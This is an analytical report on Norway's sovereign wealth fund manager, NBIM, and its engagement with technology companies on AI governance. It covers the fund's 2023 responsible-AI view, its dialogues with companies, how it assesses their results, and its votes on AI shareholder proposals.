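# Norges Bank Investment Management's engagement with technology companies on AI governance

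## What is Norges Bank Investment Management, and what does it ask of companies on AI?

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) is the part of Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, that manages the Government Pension Fund Global, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund, which the state has built up from oil and gas revenue, holds small stakes in about 7,100 listed companies. Newspapers, and often NBIM itself, call both the manager and the money "the fund". Since August 2023, NBIM has stated publicly how it thinks companies should govern AI, and it has discussed the subject with some of them in meetings.

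### The fund and its technology holdings

The fund goes back to the discovery of a very large offshore oilfield in 1969. According to *The fund in brief*, by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), parliament passed the founding law in 1990 and the fund received its first money in 1996. NBIM invests all of it abroad. The government may on average spend only the expected real return, around 3% a year, which preserves the capital and lets the fund invest for the very long term.

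The Norwegian people own the fund, with the government and parliament as their representatives. The Ministry of Finance holds formal responsibility and writes the management mandate, and Norges Bank's Executive Board delegates the daily work to NBIM. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) gives the objective as the highest possible return after costs, at an acceptable level of risk. Responsible management comes "within the scope of this objective", so NBIM has to justify anything it asks of companies on AI as good for long-run returns. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), a white paper to parliament, Norges Bank exercises its ownership rights independently of the ministry, so NBIM acts as an investor, not on a minister's instruction, when it questions an American company about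 AI.

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, down 670 billion over the quarter, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) put the value at 2.3 trillion dollars. Shares made up 72.1% of the fund at the end of June, and it owned on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world.

Its largest holdings are nearly all technology companies. The percentages and dollar values below are for 30 June 2026 and come from Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). The kroner values come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017), a web page that NBIM keeps up to date.

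| Company | Stake | Billion dollars | Billion kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | 62 | 612 |
| Apple | 1.24% | 52 | 522 |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | 50 | 499 |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | 35 | 347 |
| Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing | 1.7% | 34 | 332 |

Together these five holdings are worth about 2,300 billion kroner, a tenth of the whole fund. If all five share prices fell by 10%, the fund would lose roughly 1% of its value. The fund also holds 315 billion kroner of Amazon shares and 169 billion of Meta shares. Technology companies made up 11.9% of the fund at the end of 2022. By June 2026 they made up 32.2% of its shares, which works out at about 23% of the fund.

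NBIM can do little to reduce this exposure by selling, because the ministry and the Executive Board limit how far the portfolio may deviate from a benchmark index. That index has also become more concentrated. The ministry noted this in February 2026 and asked for an analysis, which the bank supplied that September in NBIM's *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Because NBIM will hold these companies for decades almost regardless of what happens, it has a financial interest in how they handle AI.

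### How engagement works

Engagement, or dialogue, is the practice of questioning a company in meetings and letters and trying to influence it. The fund's portfolio managers and a separate active ownership team meet companies' board members, senior managers and specialists. Norges Bank Investment Management attributes this access to the size of its investments, which is plausible. Its 1.2% holding in Alphabet, for example, is worth 50 billion dollars, and few shareholders own more. Companies also often contact the fund before their annual meetings to discuss executive pay or other items that need shareholders' approval.

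None of this lets the fund give companies orders. Other investors own close to 99% of the shares in the companies in the table, and each board answers to all its shareholders. NBIM calls itself a "minority investor" and writes in its guidance that boards "must set their own priorities". It can question, argue, vote and sometimes sell. Its rights as a shareholder may also be shrinking. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026), in the slides for its half-year results, listed fewer voting rights, less opportunity to hold boards accountable and reduced company reporting as a worldwide trend.

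The fund's time is also limited. In 2025 it held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies, fewer than one in five of those it held shares in. Some were strategic talks with the boards of the largest companies. Others concerned emissions, possible breaches of the fund's ethical guidelines, or sustainability risks that could affect a company's value, which the fund calls risk-based dialogues. In the first half of 2026 it raised governance or sustainability at 43% of its 2,058 meetings. AI was not among the three most common subjects, which were capital management, climate change and human capital.

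### The case for AI at the launch

Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, set out the fund's position on AI in August 2023 in an interview for the Reuters article *Norway wealth fund to firms*. He called AI "potentially a massive driver for productivity and efficiency" and compared it to electricity and the internet as an everyday business tool. He said companies that ignored it "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons". He expected companies to use AI in the right way and to the greatest benefit of the business.

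Carine Smith Ihenacho, the chief governance and compliance officer, saw room for investors to "fill the gap" because proper regulation did not yet exist. She called it "a good start" that American AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House a month earlier, including one to watermark AI-generated content.

### The view on responsible AI

The fund's fullest statement on AI is *Responsible artificial intelligence*, dated 15 August 2023. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho signed it with the corporate governance team. It is one of the fund's "views", which are short public statements of opinion on topical issues.

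Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that AI can bring companies large gains but also regulatory, operational and reputational risks, and that it can harm people's privacy, security and freedom or spread misinformation on a large scale. A fund that owns shares in so many companies bears some of that wider damage, because harm that one company does to the rest of the economy hurts the results of others. This reasoning gives the fund a motive to oppose harms that eventually cost its portfolio money, but a much weaker one when the victims' losses never reach a listed company. They partly address this gap by also appealing to international standards, such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply whether or not the harm costs the fund money.

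Norges Bank Investment Management supports regulation for the same reason. It expects the fund to benefit from "comprehensive and cohesive" rules on AI, because common safety standards and clear liability would make markets more predictable. It mentions an international oversight body, which many experts and companies favour, without quite endorsing the idea. It says companies should deal constructively and openly with regulators, especially if they own or develop AI systems. It places "a particular responsibility" on those companies, and told Reuters this was because the top technology companies are driving the change.

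What the fund asks of companies falls under board accountability, transparency and explainability, and robust risk management.

Board accountability means that directors answer for how the company develops and uses AI, and weigh the competitive advantage of deploying it against risks to people and society. They need expertise and resources in proportion to the company's risk exposure and business model. A supermarket chain that forecasts demand with AI presumably needs less than a developer of large models. The board should oversee the company's AI policies, keep them in line with international guidelines (the view names the OECD's AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI), and ensure that staff follow them.

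On transparency, companies should be able to explain the design, training and testing of the AI systems they develop or use, and how those systems align with human values and intent. A bank that uses a supplier's model can explain its training only if the supplier discloses it, so the request to the bank is indirectly a request to the developer. Auditors, regulators and other trusted third parties should get enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. People should know when they are dealing with AI or synthetic content, and should have access to a remedy when an AI-assisted decision harms them. Smith Ihenacho gave the example of a rejected borrower who asks the company how the algorithm works and why the loan was refused. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho concede that more complex models are harder to explain, and they do not suggest what a company should do with a useful system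 that nobody can explain.

Norges Bank Investment Management's broadest requests concern risk management. It expects companies to identify, assess and reduce risks to the business, to people and to society, and to keep effective human oversight and control of their systems. Companies should evaluate each system's limitations and the consequences if it fails, and add controls for systems that could pose "particularly severe risks". Independent parties should verify the systems, the guidelines and the risk management processes, and regular audits should follow. Independent verification may be the most consequential request in the view for AI developers, since it is the one that would let an outsider test a company's own account of its safety.

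### What the view leaves open

These expectations are general principles. The view does not define when a risk becomes particularly severe, whether by computing power, capability or number of users, or list the additional controls that would then apply. The fund does not specify who counts as independent or how often audits should take place, and it sets no deadlines. Companies should be "able to explain" their systems, but they do not have to publish any particular document or figure.

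Some vagueness is reasonable in a text meant for hospital operators and banks as well as chipmakers. To account for their differences, the fund applies a standard of proportionality to board expertise, due diligence and risk management. But this makes the view hard to use as a test. Two analysts could read the same developer's safety report and disagree about whether the company meets the fund's standard, and nothing in the view would settle the matter. In practice, the fund's staff set the standard for each company when they decide what to press for in the meeting.

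### The standing expectations on consumer interests

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our views* describes the series as "point-in-time opinions on topical issues". An expectation document has more weight and is a standing statement, addressed mainly to company boards, that the fund uses as the starting point for talks with companies on a topic. The fund has published such documents since 2008. The fund's *Expectation documents* listed eight in June 2026, on subjects from climate change to tax, and none deals with AI alone.

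The document on consumer interests covers AI. Norges Bank Investment Management (2023) presented it alongside the view in the slides for its half-year press conference that August, and outsiders did not necessarily distinguish the two kinds of text. Morrison (2023), in *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations*, wrote that NBIM "expects" board accountability, transparency and risk management from its portfolio companies, though these points come from the view.

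Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests* covers AI together with data governance and privacy. Like the view, it says companies should have policies for data and AI, human oversight and control, and additional controls where the risks to people or society are particularly severe. They should also be open with affected people about how they designed, trained and tested their systems. It is more concrete about data. Companies should collect and keep only the data they need for a stated purpose, let people withdraw consent, protect consumer data from third parties, and look for harmful biases in datasets and AI systems.

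The standing document is weaker on checking AI systems, because it omits the view's call for independent verification and regular audits. An endnote suggests figures that companies might report under data governance, privacy and AI, such as data breaches, content removal requests and the number of verified human users, but none of them measures how an AI system performs or how often it fails. The fund's strongest request to AI developers therefore comes from a 2023 opinion, while the document with formal standing treats AI mostly as a consumer protection issue.

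The fund wrote in its August 2023 view that its approach was "likely to evolve over time", but there is no sign that it has revised the text. The page carried no revision note in July 2026. The two views that the fund had published in 2026 by the start of September covered employee share ownership and environmental certificates. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests* (2024), a later edition of the expectations, added a passage on animal welfare but left the AI section unchanged and still referred readers to the 2023 view.

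## Which companies has the fund talked to about AI, and about what?

The fund publishes its position on AI but holds its talks with companies in private. It has reported planned dialogues on responsible AI with 5 companies in 2023 and with up to 26 in 2024. Its report for 2025 gives no figure, and none of the three reports names the companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from these annual reports, though Smith Ihenacho, the fund's governance chief, has added some detail in interviews.

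| Year | Companies in planned AI dialogues | Sectors | Companies met on any subject | Share in AI dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Technology | 1,358 | 0.4% |
| 2024 | Up to 26 | Technology and consumer (15), healthcare (11) | 1,342 | 1.9% |
| 2025 | No figure | No breakdown | 1,341 | Unknown |

### 2023: sixty boards, five dialogues

The fund was talking to technology companies about AI before it published its view. Smith Ihenacho told Reuters in August 2023 that it had already discussed AI with the large American technology companies in its portfolio and would continue to do so. *Responsible investment 2023* reports that AI came up at 120 company meetings in 2020, 173 in 2021 and 177 in 2022. The number rose to 631 in 2023, about one in five of the fund's meetings that year.

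Most of those 631 meetings probably had little to do with governance. The chart covers any company meeting "where AI was discussed", so a meeting where a portfolio manager asked a software company about its AI revenue would presumably count. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, investors were asking nearly every company about AI.

The thematic dialogues are better evidence. The fund used this name for a planned series of talks with a group of companies on one issue, with objectives set in advance. In 2023 it started one on responsible AI with five technology companies that "play a key role in developing AI systems and models". Of the 13 dialogues in that year's appendix, only the one with three British water utilities included fewer companies. The one on human rights in conflict areas included 29.

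The fund also shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest portfolio companies, twelve times as many as took part in the dialogue. Sharing a document is a much smaller step, though, and need not involve a conversation.

The fund chose three priorities for its further work with companies: harm to children in digital environments, the use of AI in healthcare, and board oversight of AI at companies that develop models and systems. Its dialogue with the five technology companies matches the third priority.

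Outside its company meetings, the fund joined an expert group on AI risk and accountability supported by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It was still a member in 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Participation in organisations and initiatives*. It also joined a World Economic Forum project on how investors can promote responsible AI. That project probably led to the Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), a white paper based on more than 100 interviews. The paper encourages investors to raise responsible AI with company boards and investment partners, and argues that doing so can reduce risk and help growth by increasing customers' trust in the company. The Forum published it with the Canadian pension fund CPP Investments, according to the World Economic Forum podcast episode *What role do investors have in ensuring AI is safe?*

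The fund engaged less with regulators about AI than with companies. It supports AI regulation, but none of the 27 public consultations it answered in 2023 was about AI. They covered subjects such as climate reporting and takeover rules.

### 2024: consumer and healthcare companies join

By the end of 2024, the technology dialogue had grown to 15 companies, including consumer companies that use AI systems, and a separate dialogue covered 11 companies in pharmaceuticals and health care services, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Thematic dialogues in 2024*. The fund does not say how many of the 15 are AI developers and how many are users, so the number of developers may still be about five, with all the growth coming from consumer companies.

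The fund states the same aims for both groups. It wanted to convey its view on responsible AI and to understand each company's governance structures and risk management systems. Its last aim, the only one that requires a company to do more than meet the fund and answer questions, was to encourage the companies to conduct due diligence and to manage risks to business, people and society "as appropriate".

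It is unclear when the healthcare talks began. The fund listed them as ongoing rather than new in 2024, but they are not on its 2023 list. The fund may have first approached healthcare companies late in 2023, or it may have treated the healthcare group as an offshoot of the original dialogue.

Together the two dialogues involved 26 companies, or fewer if any took part in both. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024*, the fund met 1,342 companies that year, so fewer than 2% of them took part in a planned dialogue on AI.

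This percentage understates the importance of the dialogues if the 15 companies include the fund's largest holdings. Talks with the five largest alone would matter more than talks with several hundred small manufacturers. The fund does not report what share of its portfolio the AI dialogues covered. It does report a comparable figure for climate, saying that the 141 companies in its 2024 net zero dialogues produced 46% of its financed emissions, which are the emissions attributed to its investments.

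In August 2023, the fund told Reuters that it would concentrate on healthcare, finance and large technology companies, because their use of AI would have an especially strong effect on consumers. But finance was not among the three priorities it reported in February 2024, and its 2024 list has no AI dialogue with banks or insurers. Lack of access is unlikely to be the reason, since the fund had started climate talks with 18 banks in 2023. It may have raised AI with banks in ordinary meetings, which these lists do not cover.

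### Children in digital environments

In the 2023 view, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho asked companies to take particular care over AI's effects on vulnerable people, such as children. The fund then made children online one of its three priorities, but the only planned dialogue on the subject was over by the end of 2023. In that dialogue, the fund spoke with 13 telecommunications companies about how they manage risks to children and encouraged them to carry out child rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a company's products or operations affect children's rights.

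The 2024 list shows the same dialogue as concluded, with the same 13 companies and the same description, so it appears to be a repeated entry rather than a second round of talks. The description does not mention AI. Telecommunications companies mostly sell access to services that others have built, so these talks are at best indirect evidence of what the fund asks developers of chatbots or recommendation systems.

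In 2024 the fund began working with UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, on guidance for what companies should disclose about their impact on children in the digital environment. Smith Ihenacho hoped it would help the fund "better understand the efforts companies are making", IPE reported. The partners studied what companies already disclosed, held a webinar on the first findings, and discussed a draft in Geneva with companies, investors and civil society groups. The fund lists itself as a grantor as well as a co-organiser, so it paid at least part of the cost.

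Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* cites a UNICEF review of 195 corporate reports, in which only 27% of companies disclosed anything meaningful about children's digital rights. The guidance, published in 2025, makes recommendations for several sectors, including technology. The fund does not suggest that companies have to follow them, but it can use them to make specific requests in meetings, which it cannot do with its view on AI. The recommendations cover the whole digital environment, of which AI is only one part.

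### 2025: no figures for AI

The fund dropped the thematic category from its 2025 report, published on 26 February 2026. Apart from regular meetings, it now sorts its talks into strategic board, net zero, risk-based and ethical criteria dialogues. It held 66 risk-based dialogues in 2025 but does not break them down by subject.

The report does not give the number of companies the fund engaged on AI governance, or any objectives or results for such talks. It also does not update the 2023 chart of meetings about AI. Its table of meeting subjects has no row for AI, but neither did the tables for 2023 and 2024. The closest rows are consumer interests, which came up at 97 meetings in 2025, and data privacy, which came up at 16. Some of those meetings may have been about AI.

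The AI talks may have continued. The 66 risk-based dialogues covered "topics across our sustainability expectations", which include the document on consumer interests and its section on AI. The fund also refers readers to its website for more about ongoing dialogues. But it gave the dialogue on conflict areas, which appeared beside the AI dialogues in the 2024 list, its own page and reported 25 meetings on it. Most likely, the AI talks had become a lower priority for the fund, or at least it had little it wanted to report about them.

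Most of what the fund writes about AI in the 2025 report concerns its own use of the technology. The fund now uses large language models to screen every company on its first day in the equity portfolio for signs of problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. A spokesperson told TradeArabia that the team monitoring these risks has used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024.

The fund's leadership is still interested in AI itself. In *Opening statement at the hearing on the Government Pension Fund*, Tangen (2026) told a parliamentary committee in May that AI was "the most important development taking place". He had just described technology and data as one of the fund's core strengths.

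### Which companies took part

The fund does not name any of the companies it has talked to about AI. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are obvious candidates for the original five, since they are among the fund's largest holdings and all develop AI models. They also fit Smith Ihenacho's remark about "large" American technology companies. But this is a guess, and the fund has not confirmed it.

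The fund almost certainly did not talk to some important developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies in 2023 and 2024. Its dialogues are with the listed companies whose shares it owns. It could have asked Microsoft about OpenAI, or Amazon about Anthropic, but there is no record of whether it did.

The fund's figures for data privacy give a rough idea of which companies it talks to about subjects related to AI. In 2024 it discussed privacy at 25 meetings, with companies that made up 12% of its equity portfolio by value. At most 25 companies were involved, so they averaged about 0.5% of the portfolio each or more, some 40 times the average for the fund's 8,500 holdings. They therefore very likely included some of the biggest technology companies. In 2025 the fund held 16 such meetings, with companies that made up only 3% of the portfolio.

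The fund does name companies when it writes about other subjects. It listed Broadcom, which makes chips and software, among its strategic board dialogues in 2023, and the IT services company Capgemini in 2024. The topics in those lists include strategy, succession and pay, but not AI. For climate, the fund's website shows whether the companies it engages with have a science-based net zero target. So the fund has no general rule against identifying the companies it talks to, though it may have promised confidentiality in particular cases.

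In 2023 the fund contacted Axon Enterprise, which makes stun guns and body cameras for the police, about its human rights due diligence for "certain products". This is the closest the fund comes to naming a company in connection with the risks of a technology. Axon also sells software that uses AI, but the fund does not specify which products it meant. It handled the case as a response to an incident or a high risk rating, separately from the AI dialogue.

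### What the fund raised

The role of the board is the best documented theme. It was a priority in 2023, the stated aims of both AI dialogues cover governance structures, and Smith Ihenacho spoke about it at length in August 2024. In Reuters' *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), she said "a lot of competence building needs to be done at board level". She wanted directors to understand as a group how the company uses AI and to have a policy on it, but she was not asking each board to appoint an AI expert.

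She said a board should be able to say what the company's policy on AI is, whether its risk is high or low, where customers encounter AI, and whether the company is open about it. She said that with the large technology companies, the fund spends more time on governance structure: "Is the board involved? Do you have a proper policy on AI?"

These are reasonable opening questions. They may be quite demanding for a retailer that has just started using AI, but they are much easier for a large developer. Google, for example, published AI principles in 2018, so by 2024 it could answer the policy question without having changed anything. It is harder to establish whether the board is really involved, and a shareholder who asks in a meeting depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

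The published aims of both AI dialogues also include due diligence, which means finding out what harm a company's activities could do and acting to prevent or reduce it. The aims do not specify what this would involve for an AI model, such as which tests to run before release or who should review the results. They also leave out independent verification and regular audits, the most demanding requests in the 2023 view. The fund may well raise these when it conveys the view to a company, but it does not list them as aims.

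There is less evidence of what the fund has asked companies to do about human rights. Its stated aims for the AI dialogues mention risks to people and society, and the view it wants to convey in them draws on the UN's principles on business and human rights. The fund's 2024 report also includes the objective "Company to conduct a human rights impact assessment", but only as a general example, without connecting it to AI or to any company. The only impact assessments the fund is known to have requested in a digital setting are on child rights, from the 13 telecommunications companies.

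Disclosure is the theme with the least support in the AI dialogues themselves. The fund wanted to understand how the companies in its two AI dialogues govern AI, but it did not list getting them to publish that information as a goal. The three other dialogues it listed as ongoing in 2024 all had the stated aim of getting companies to publish more, whether about their tax governance, their anti-corruption work, or their human rights policies in conflict areas.

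The fund also presses for disclosure by writing each year to companies that report poorly on sustainability, 107 of them in 2024. Consumer interests are among the topics it checks, and its expectations on that topic include AI, so some of these letters could have mentioned AI. The letters still differ from the AI dialogues because they go to the companies with the weakest reporting, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for how AI develops.

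## What does the fund say the talks achieved, and how far can that be checked?

The fund's annual reports contain one set of results for its AI talks, a small chart covering the 15 technology and consumer companies it was engaging at the end of 2024. The fund's own staff set the objectives and judged whether they had been met. The fund can meet some objectives, such as explaining its view on responsible AI, almost entirely on its own, so a good score does not necessarily mean that any company changed its practices.

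### How the fund scores a dialogue

Before approaching a company about governance or sustainability, the fund's staff write down one or more objectives, and they then log progress in a tracking system. Norges Bank Investment Management sorts these objectives into four kinds and gives examples of each. An "understand" objective is to learn something, such as how the company plans to recruit and retain the right people. A "convey" objective is to tell the company something, such as the fund's expectations on biodiversity. A "relate" objective is to build a relationship, for instance by meeting an incoming board chair. With an "impact" objective, the fund asks the company to change, for instance by making its chief executive wait at least five years before shares vest.

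The fund achieves a convey objective once it has spoken. It achieves an impact objective only if the company acts.

Staff then give each objective one of four statuses: too early to assess, not achieved, partial progress or achieved. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment report 2024* (2025), a set of slides, charts these statuses for the dialogue on human rights in conflict areas. Of the fund's 187 objectives for 38 companies, 80 were achieved, 44 showed partial progress, 24 were not achieved and 39 were too early to assess. The chart does not show whether the 80 were mostly new company policies or mostly presentations by the fund, a difference that matters a lot.

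The fund's climate figures do separate them. Norges Bank Investment Management's *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025) evaluates 253 dialogues about net zero emissions.

| Kind of objective | Number | Full or partial success | No progress | Too early to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convey | 232 | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| Relate | 145 | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Understand | 249 | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Impact: disclosure | 76 | 26% | 12% | 62% |
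| Impact: policy or target | 101 | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The fund counts 58% of its climate objectives as full or partial successes. But judging by the table, about nine in ten of those successes were "convey", "relate" or "understand" objectives, which a company can meet without changing anything.

The low rates for impact partly reflect timing, since 93% of the dialogues were still open. Excluding objectives that were too early to assess, the fund had at least partial success with about two thirds of its requests for disclosure and slightly over a third of its requests for a policy or target. The easy cases may have come first, which would make both figures too high. Disclosure may therefore be the change the fund is best at getting, but the fund did not list it as an aim of its AI talks.

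In its climate talks, the fund reports success on 29% of its objectives with technology companies and no progress on 46%, while success rates in the other main sectors ranged from 54% to 68%. This is weak evidence about talks on AI, because the technology group was small and the subject was emissions. The fund also reports success on 62% of its objectives at large companies and 31% at small ones, which suggests better prospects with the big AI developers, since they are very large.

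### The 2024 result for AI

The AI chart counts objectives by status but, unlike the net zero chart in the same report, does not split them by kind. The chart's text has five numbers (15, 4, 8, 9 and 13) for four statuses, and nothing shows which number belongs to which status. The Norwegian edition of the report, *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2024*, has the same five numbers in the same order, so any breakdown into achieved and not achieved would be a guess.

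If all of the numbers, or all but one, are counts of objectives, the fund had between 34 and 49 objectives for the 15 companies, or two to three each. That would fit the dialogue's three aims, of which only encouraging due diligence would count as impact. If the fund set one objective per aim for most companies, it could have achieved about two thirds of its objectives even if the companies only listened and answered questions.

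The annual report has no chart for the 11 healthcare companies, but it refers readers to the fund's website for the progress of other dialogues. The overview there has a progress column of graphics, which probably includes a result for healthcare. The fund says on its website that it shares information about "the progress of the dialogues across topics", but its report for 2025, which dropped the thematic category, gives no result for any AI dialogue.

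### How the fund tested its climate talks

On climate, besides scoring itself, the fund tracked 59 companies that had no credible net zero target when its talks with them began. By May 2025, ten of them (17%) had adopted one. The fund counted a target as credible if the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets, had validated it, or if it met the fund's own criteria, including an emissions cut of at least 90% by 2050.

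The fund then compared the 59 companies with two groups it had not engaged. For the first group, it matched each of the 59 with the company in the same country and industry that was closest in emissions and total assets. The second group came from the fund's ranking of companies by how much they add to its financed emissions. It engages the companies that make up the top 70%, so it used those in the next 7.5% for comparison. Because its talks had started at different times, it counted new targets in this second group from three different dates.

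| Group | Companies | Adopted a target |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged by the fund | 59 | 17% |
| Matched companies | 59 | 7% |
| Near-miss companies, from April 2023 | 46 | 2% |
| Near-miss companies, from January 2023 | 48 | 4% |
| Near-miss companies, from October 2021 | 55 | 16% |

Norges Bank Investment Management wrote in its 2025 report that the difference "held across control groups". That is a generous description because, counting from October 2021, about nine of the 55 near-miss companies set a target, almost the same rate as among the engaged companies.

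That comparison is unfair to the fund, because the near-miss companies had over three and a half years to act, while the engaged companies had about 26 months on average. But the later starting dates favour the fund. Most of the near-miss companies that set a target did so before January 2023, and the fund drops them when it counts from 2023. Yet 26 of the 59 engaged companies were already in talks by the end of 2022, and any targets they set before 2023 still count.

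The matched pairs are the best evidence. There were ten adopters among the engaged companies and four among the others, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the talks had no effect, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur about 15% of the time.

Even a clear difference would not prove that the fund caused it. The matching accounts for country, industry, size and emissions, but not for whether managers were already planning a target or who else was pressing them. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of more than 600 investors, was also engaging 17% of the 59 companies the fund engaged, but only 7% of the matched ones. The fund accepts that it "cannot prove direct causation".

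One of the fund's own case studies shows how hard it is to check what the talks achieved. In September 2023 the fund sent its climate plan to a North American steel producer, with which it had already been in talks for several years, and asked for a meeting. Days before the meeting, the company announced a net zero target, new interim targets and a transition plan. The fund presents this as an example of its influence. It may be, but preparing such a plan presumably takes longer than the two months after the fund's request. The earlier talks, other investors or the company's customers could have been the main reason.

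A company can also set a target without changing what it does. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied companies that adopted net zero commitments at different times and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Hastreiter (2024) found that Climate Action 100+ led companies to set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but found no evidence that it improved their disclosure or reduced their emissions. In the same way, boards could easily approve AI policies while developers carry on much as before.

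### What a test for AI would need

The 2025 report includes a comparison of this kind only for climate. To make one for AI, the fund would first need an outcome that outsiders can observe, such as a published board policy on AI or an independent audit of a major model. It would then need to record which companies already had this before the talks, and track the companies it talked to alongside similar companies it did not.

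For the large AI developers, the main problem would be finding similar companies that the fund has not engaged. Only a handful of listed companies build leading models, and the fund may have engaged all of them. Healthcare would be easier, since the fund engaged 11 companies in a sector with hundreds of listed ones. But with a group that small, only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance.

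The fund already has some of the tools for checking what its AI talks achieved. It scores companies' disclosures against its expectations, and for 2025 it published scores for climate (52%), anti-corruption (50%), human rights (36%) and nature (36%), but none for AI. For the climate study, it had ten large language models read the notes from 31,971 company meetings and rate how substantial any discussion of climate was. Portfolio managers held 86% of the climate meetings without the fund's environmental specialists, and those meetings scored much lower on average than the ones the specialists joined.

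A similar search for AI could show how many of the 631 meetings where AI came up in 2023 went beyond a question about revenue. It would measure only the quality of the conversations, but the fund has not yet published even that.

### Did the fund lose interest in AI?

Without results for 2025, readers might look instead for a trend in how often the fund raised related subjects. The figures for 2023 come from Norges Bank Investment Management (2024) and the others from its next two annual reports.

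| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 50 | 25 | 16 | −68% |
| Climate change | 812 | 727 | 422 | −48% |
| Consumer interests | 178 | 157 | 97 | −46% |
| Human capital | 559 | 492 | 369 | −34% |
| Human rights | 121 | 111 | 84 | −31% |
| All company meetings | 3,298 | 3,313 | 3,198 | −3% |

In 2025 the fund held fewer meetings than in 2023 on every environmental and social subject it lists, so the counts do not show a retreat from AI in particular. Meetings on data privacy and consumer interests, the subjects closest to AI, fell sharply, but so did meetings on climate, which the fund treats as a core part of its work. Data privacy meetings fell faster than climate meetings, but only by 34.

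The total number of meetings barely changed, so the fund either raised sustainability less often or recorded it differently. It renamed several of its governance categories in 2025, and its climate study found that staff had applied different thresholds for what counts as a discussion of climate. KFGO (2026) reported that a campaign group had accused the fund of a "pullback from active engagement", though the group's evidence was the fund's votes at oil and gas companies.

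### Who else was pressing the companies

One could also check, without relying on the fund's own records, whether technology companies now disclose more about AI or have stronger board oversight. But an improvement would be weak evidence of the fund's influence, because other investors were asking for similar things and some of them started earlier.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental performance, runs an investor coalition on ethical AI. According to Storebrand Asset Management's *A human centred architecture for AI*, the coalition's members began engaging companies in September 2022, almost a year before the fund published its view, starting with those that had no public principles on ethical AI. In the second phase, which started in February 2024, the investors represented more than 8.5 trillion dollars, several times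 the size of the fund. They ask companies for policies and mechanisms to ensure that AI is developed and applied ethically and with respect for human rights. These requests overlap heavily with the fund's view.

A company that published its first AI principles in 2024 may have been responding to this coalition, the fund or its customers. It may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which became law that year. Most likely it had several reasons, and its managers might not be able to say which mattered most.

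The fund checked how far its net zero dialogues overlapped with other investors' work, and found that Climate Action 100+ was engaging only 65 of the 252 companies. Outsiders cannot check this overlap for the AI talks, because the fund does not name the companies.

### Confidential talks and published results

In Norges Bank Investment Management's 2025 report, Smith Ihenacho writes that the fund prefers "constructive dialogue" and does not "micromanage" boards or dictate operational decisions. She also writes that companies listen when the fund raises material issues. Privacy probably helps. A director may admit to a shareholder that the board does not really understand the company's AI models, but not if the admission could end up in an annual report. A company may also find it easier to change course if nobody can present the change as a defeat.

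One reason for the fund to name the companies it is pressing on AI, and to say what it is asking for, is that some other investors might then press for the same things. Since 2021 the fund has announced its votes five days before shareholder meetings. Preliminary research found that when it says it will vote against a proposal, the share of votes against rises by 3 percentage points on average, because other shareholders follow.

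The fund also names companies in more awkward situations. Its 2024 examples of dialogues that followed an incident or a sign of high risk include the ride-hailing company Lyft, under the heading of data privacy, user protection and safety. Being named as a company that discusses responsible AI would probably be no more embarrassing than that.

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold what a director said in a meeting, a weaker reason to withhold the names of the companies, and hardly a reason to withhold totals. The fund could publish, as it already has for climate, how many of its AI objectives required a company to change and how many of those it achieved, without identifying anyone.

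## What can the fund do when talking is not enough?

If talks with a company fail, the fund can write to the board, support a shareholder proposal, vote against directors, file its own proposal or sell its shares. Until November 2025, Norges Bank could also exclude a company from the fund on ethical grounds. Voting for other shareholders' proposals is the only one of these steps the fund has clearly used to press companies on AI. It sent its view on AI to 60 boards in 2023, but to introduce that view, not because talks had failed. Some of its yearly letters to companies with weak sustainability reporting may also have mentioned AI.

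### How the fund judges a shareholder proposal

In the United States, an investor who has held shares worth 2,000 dollars for three years can put a request to a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these votes are advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority.

Under the three-stage test in NBIM's *Our voting* (2025), the fund considers whether the issue is material to the company, whether the proposal is too prescriptive, and what the company has already done. It generally supports proposals that point to material gaps in disclosure, strategy or performance, especially at companies that lag behind their peers. It is more cautious about rigid demands and about requests that intrude on the board's responsibility for strategy.

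NBIM has opposed shareholder proposals on AI for different reasons. In December 2024, shareholders asked Microsoft to report on the risks of using AI for oil and gas production. NBIM voted against the proposal because it did not see this as a material risk or a salient issue for the sector. In May 2024, shareholders asked Amazon to create a board committee on the human rights risks of AI. NBIM opposed this because Amazon did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported those risks.

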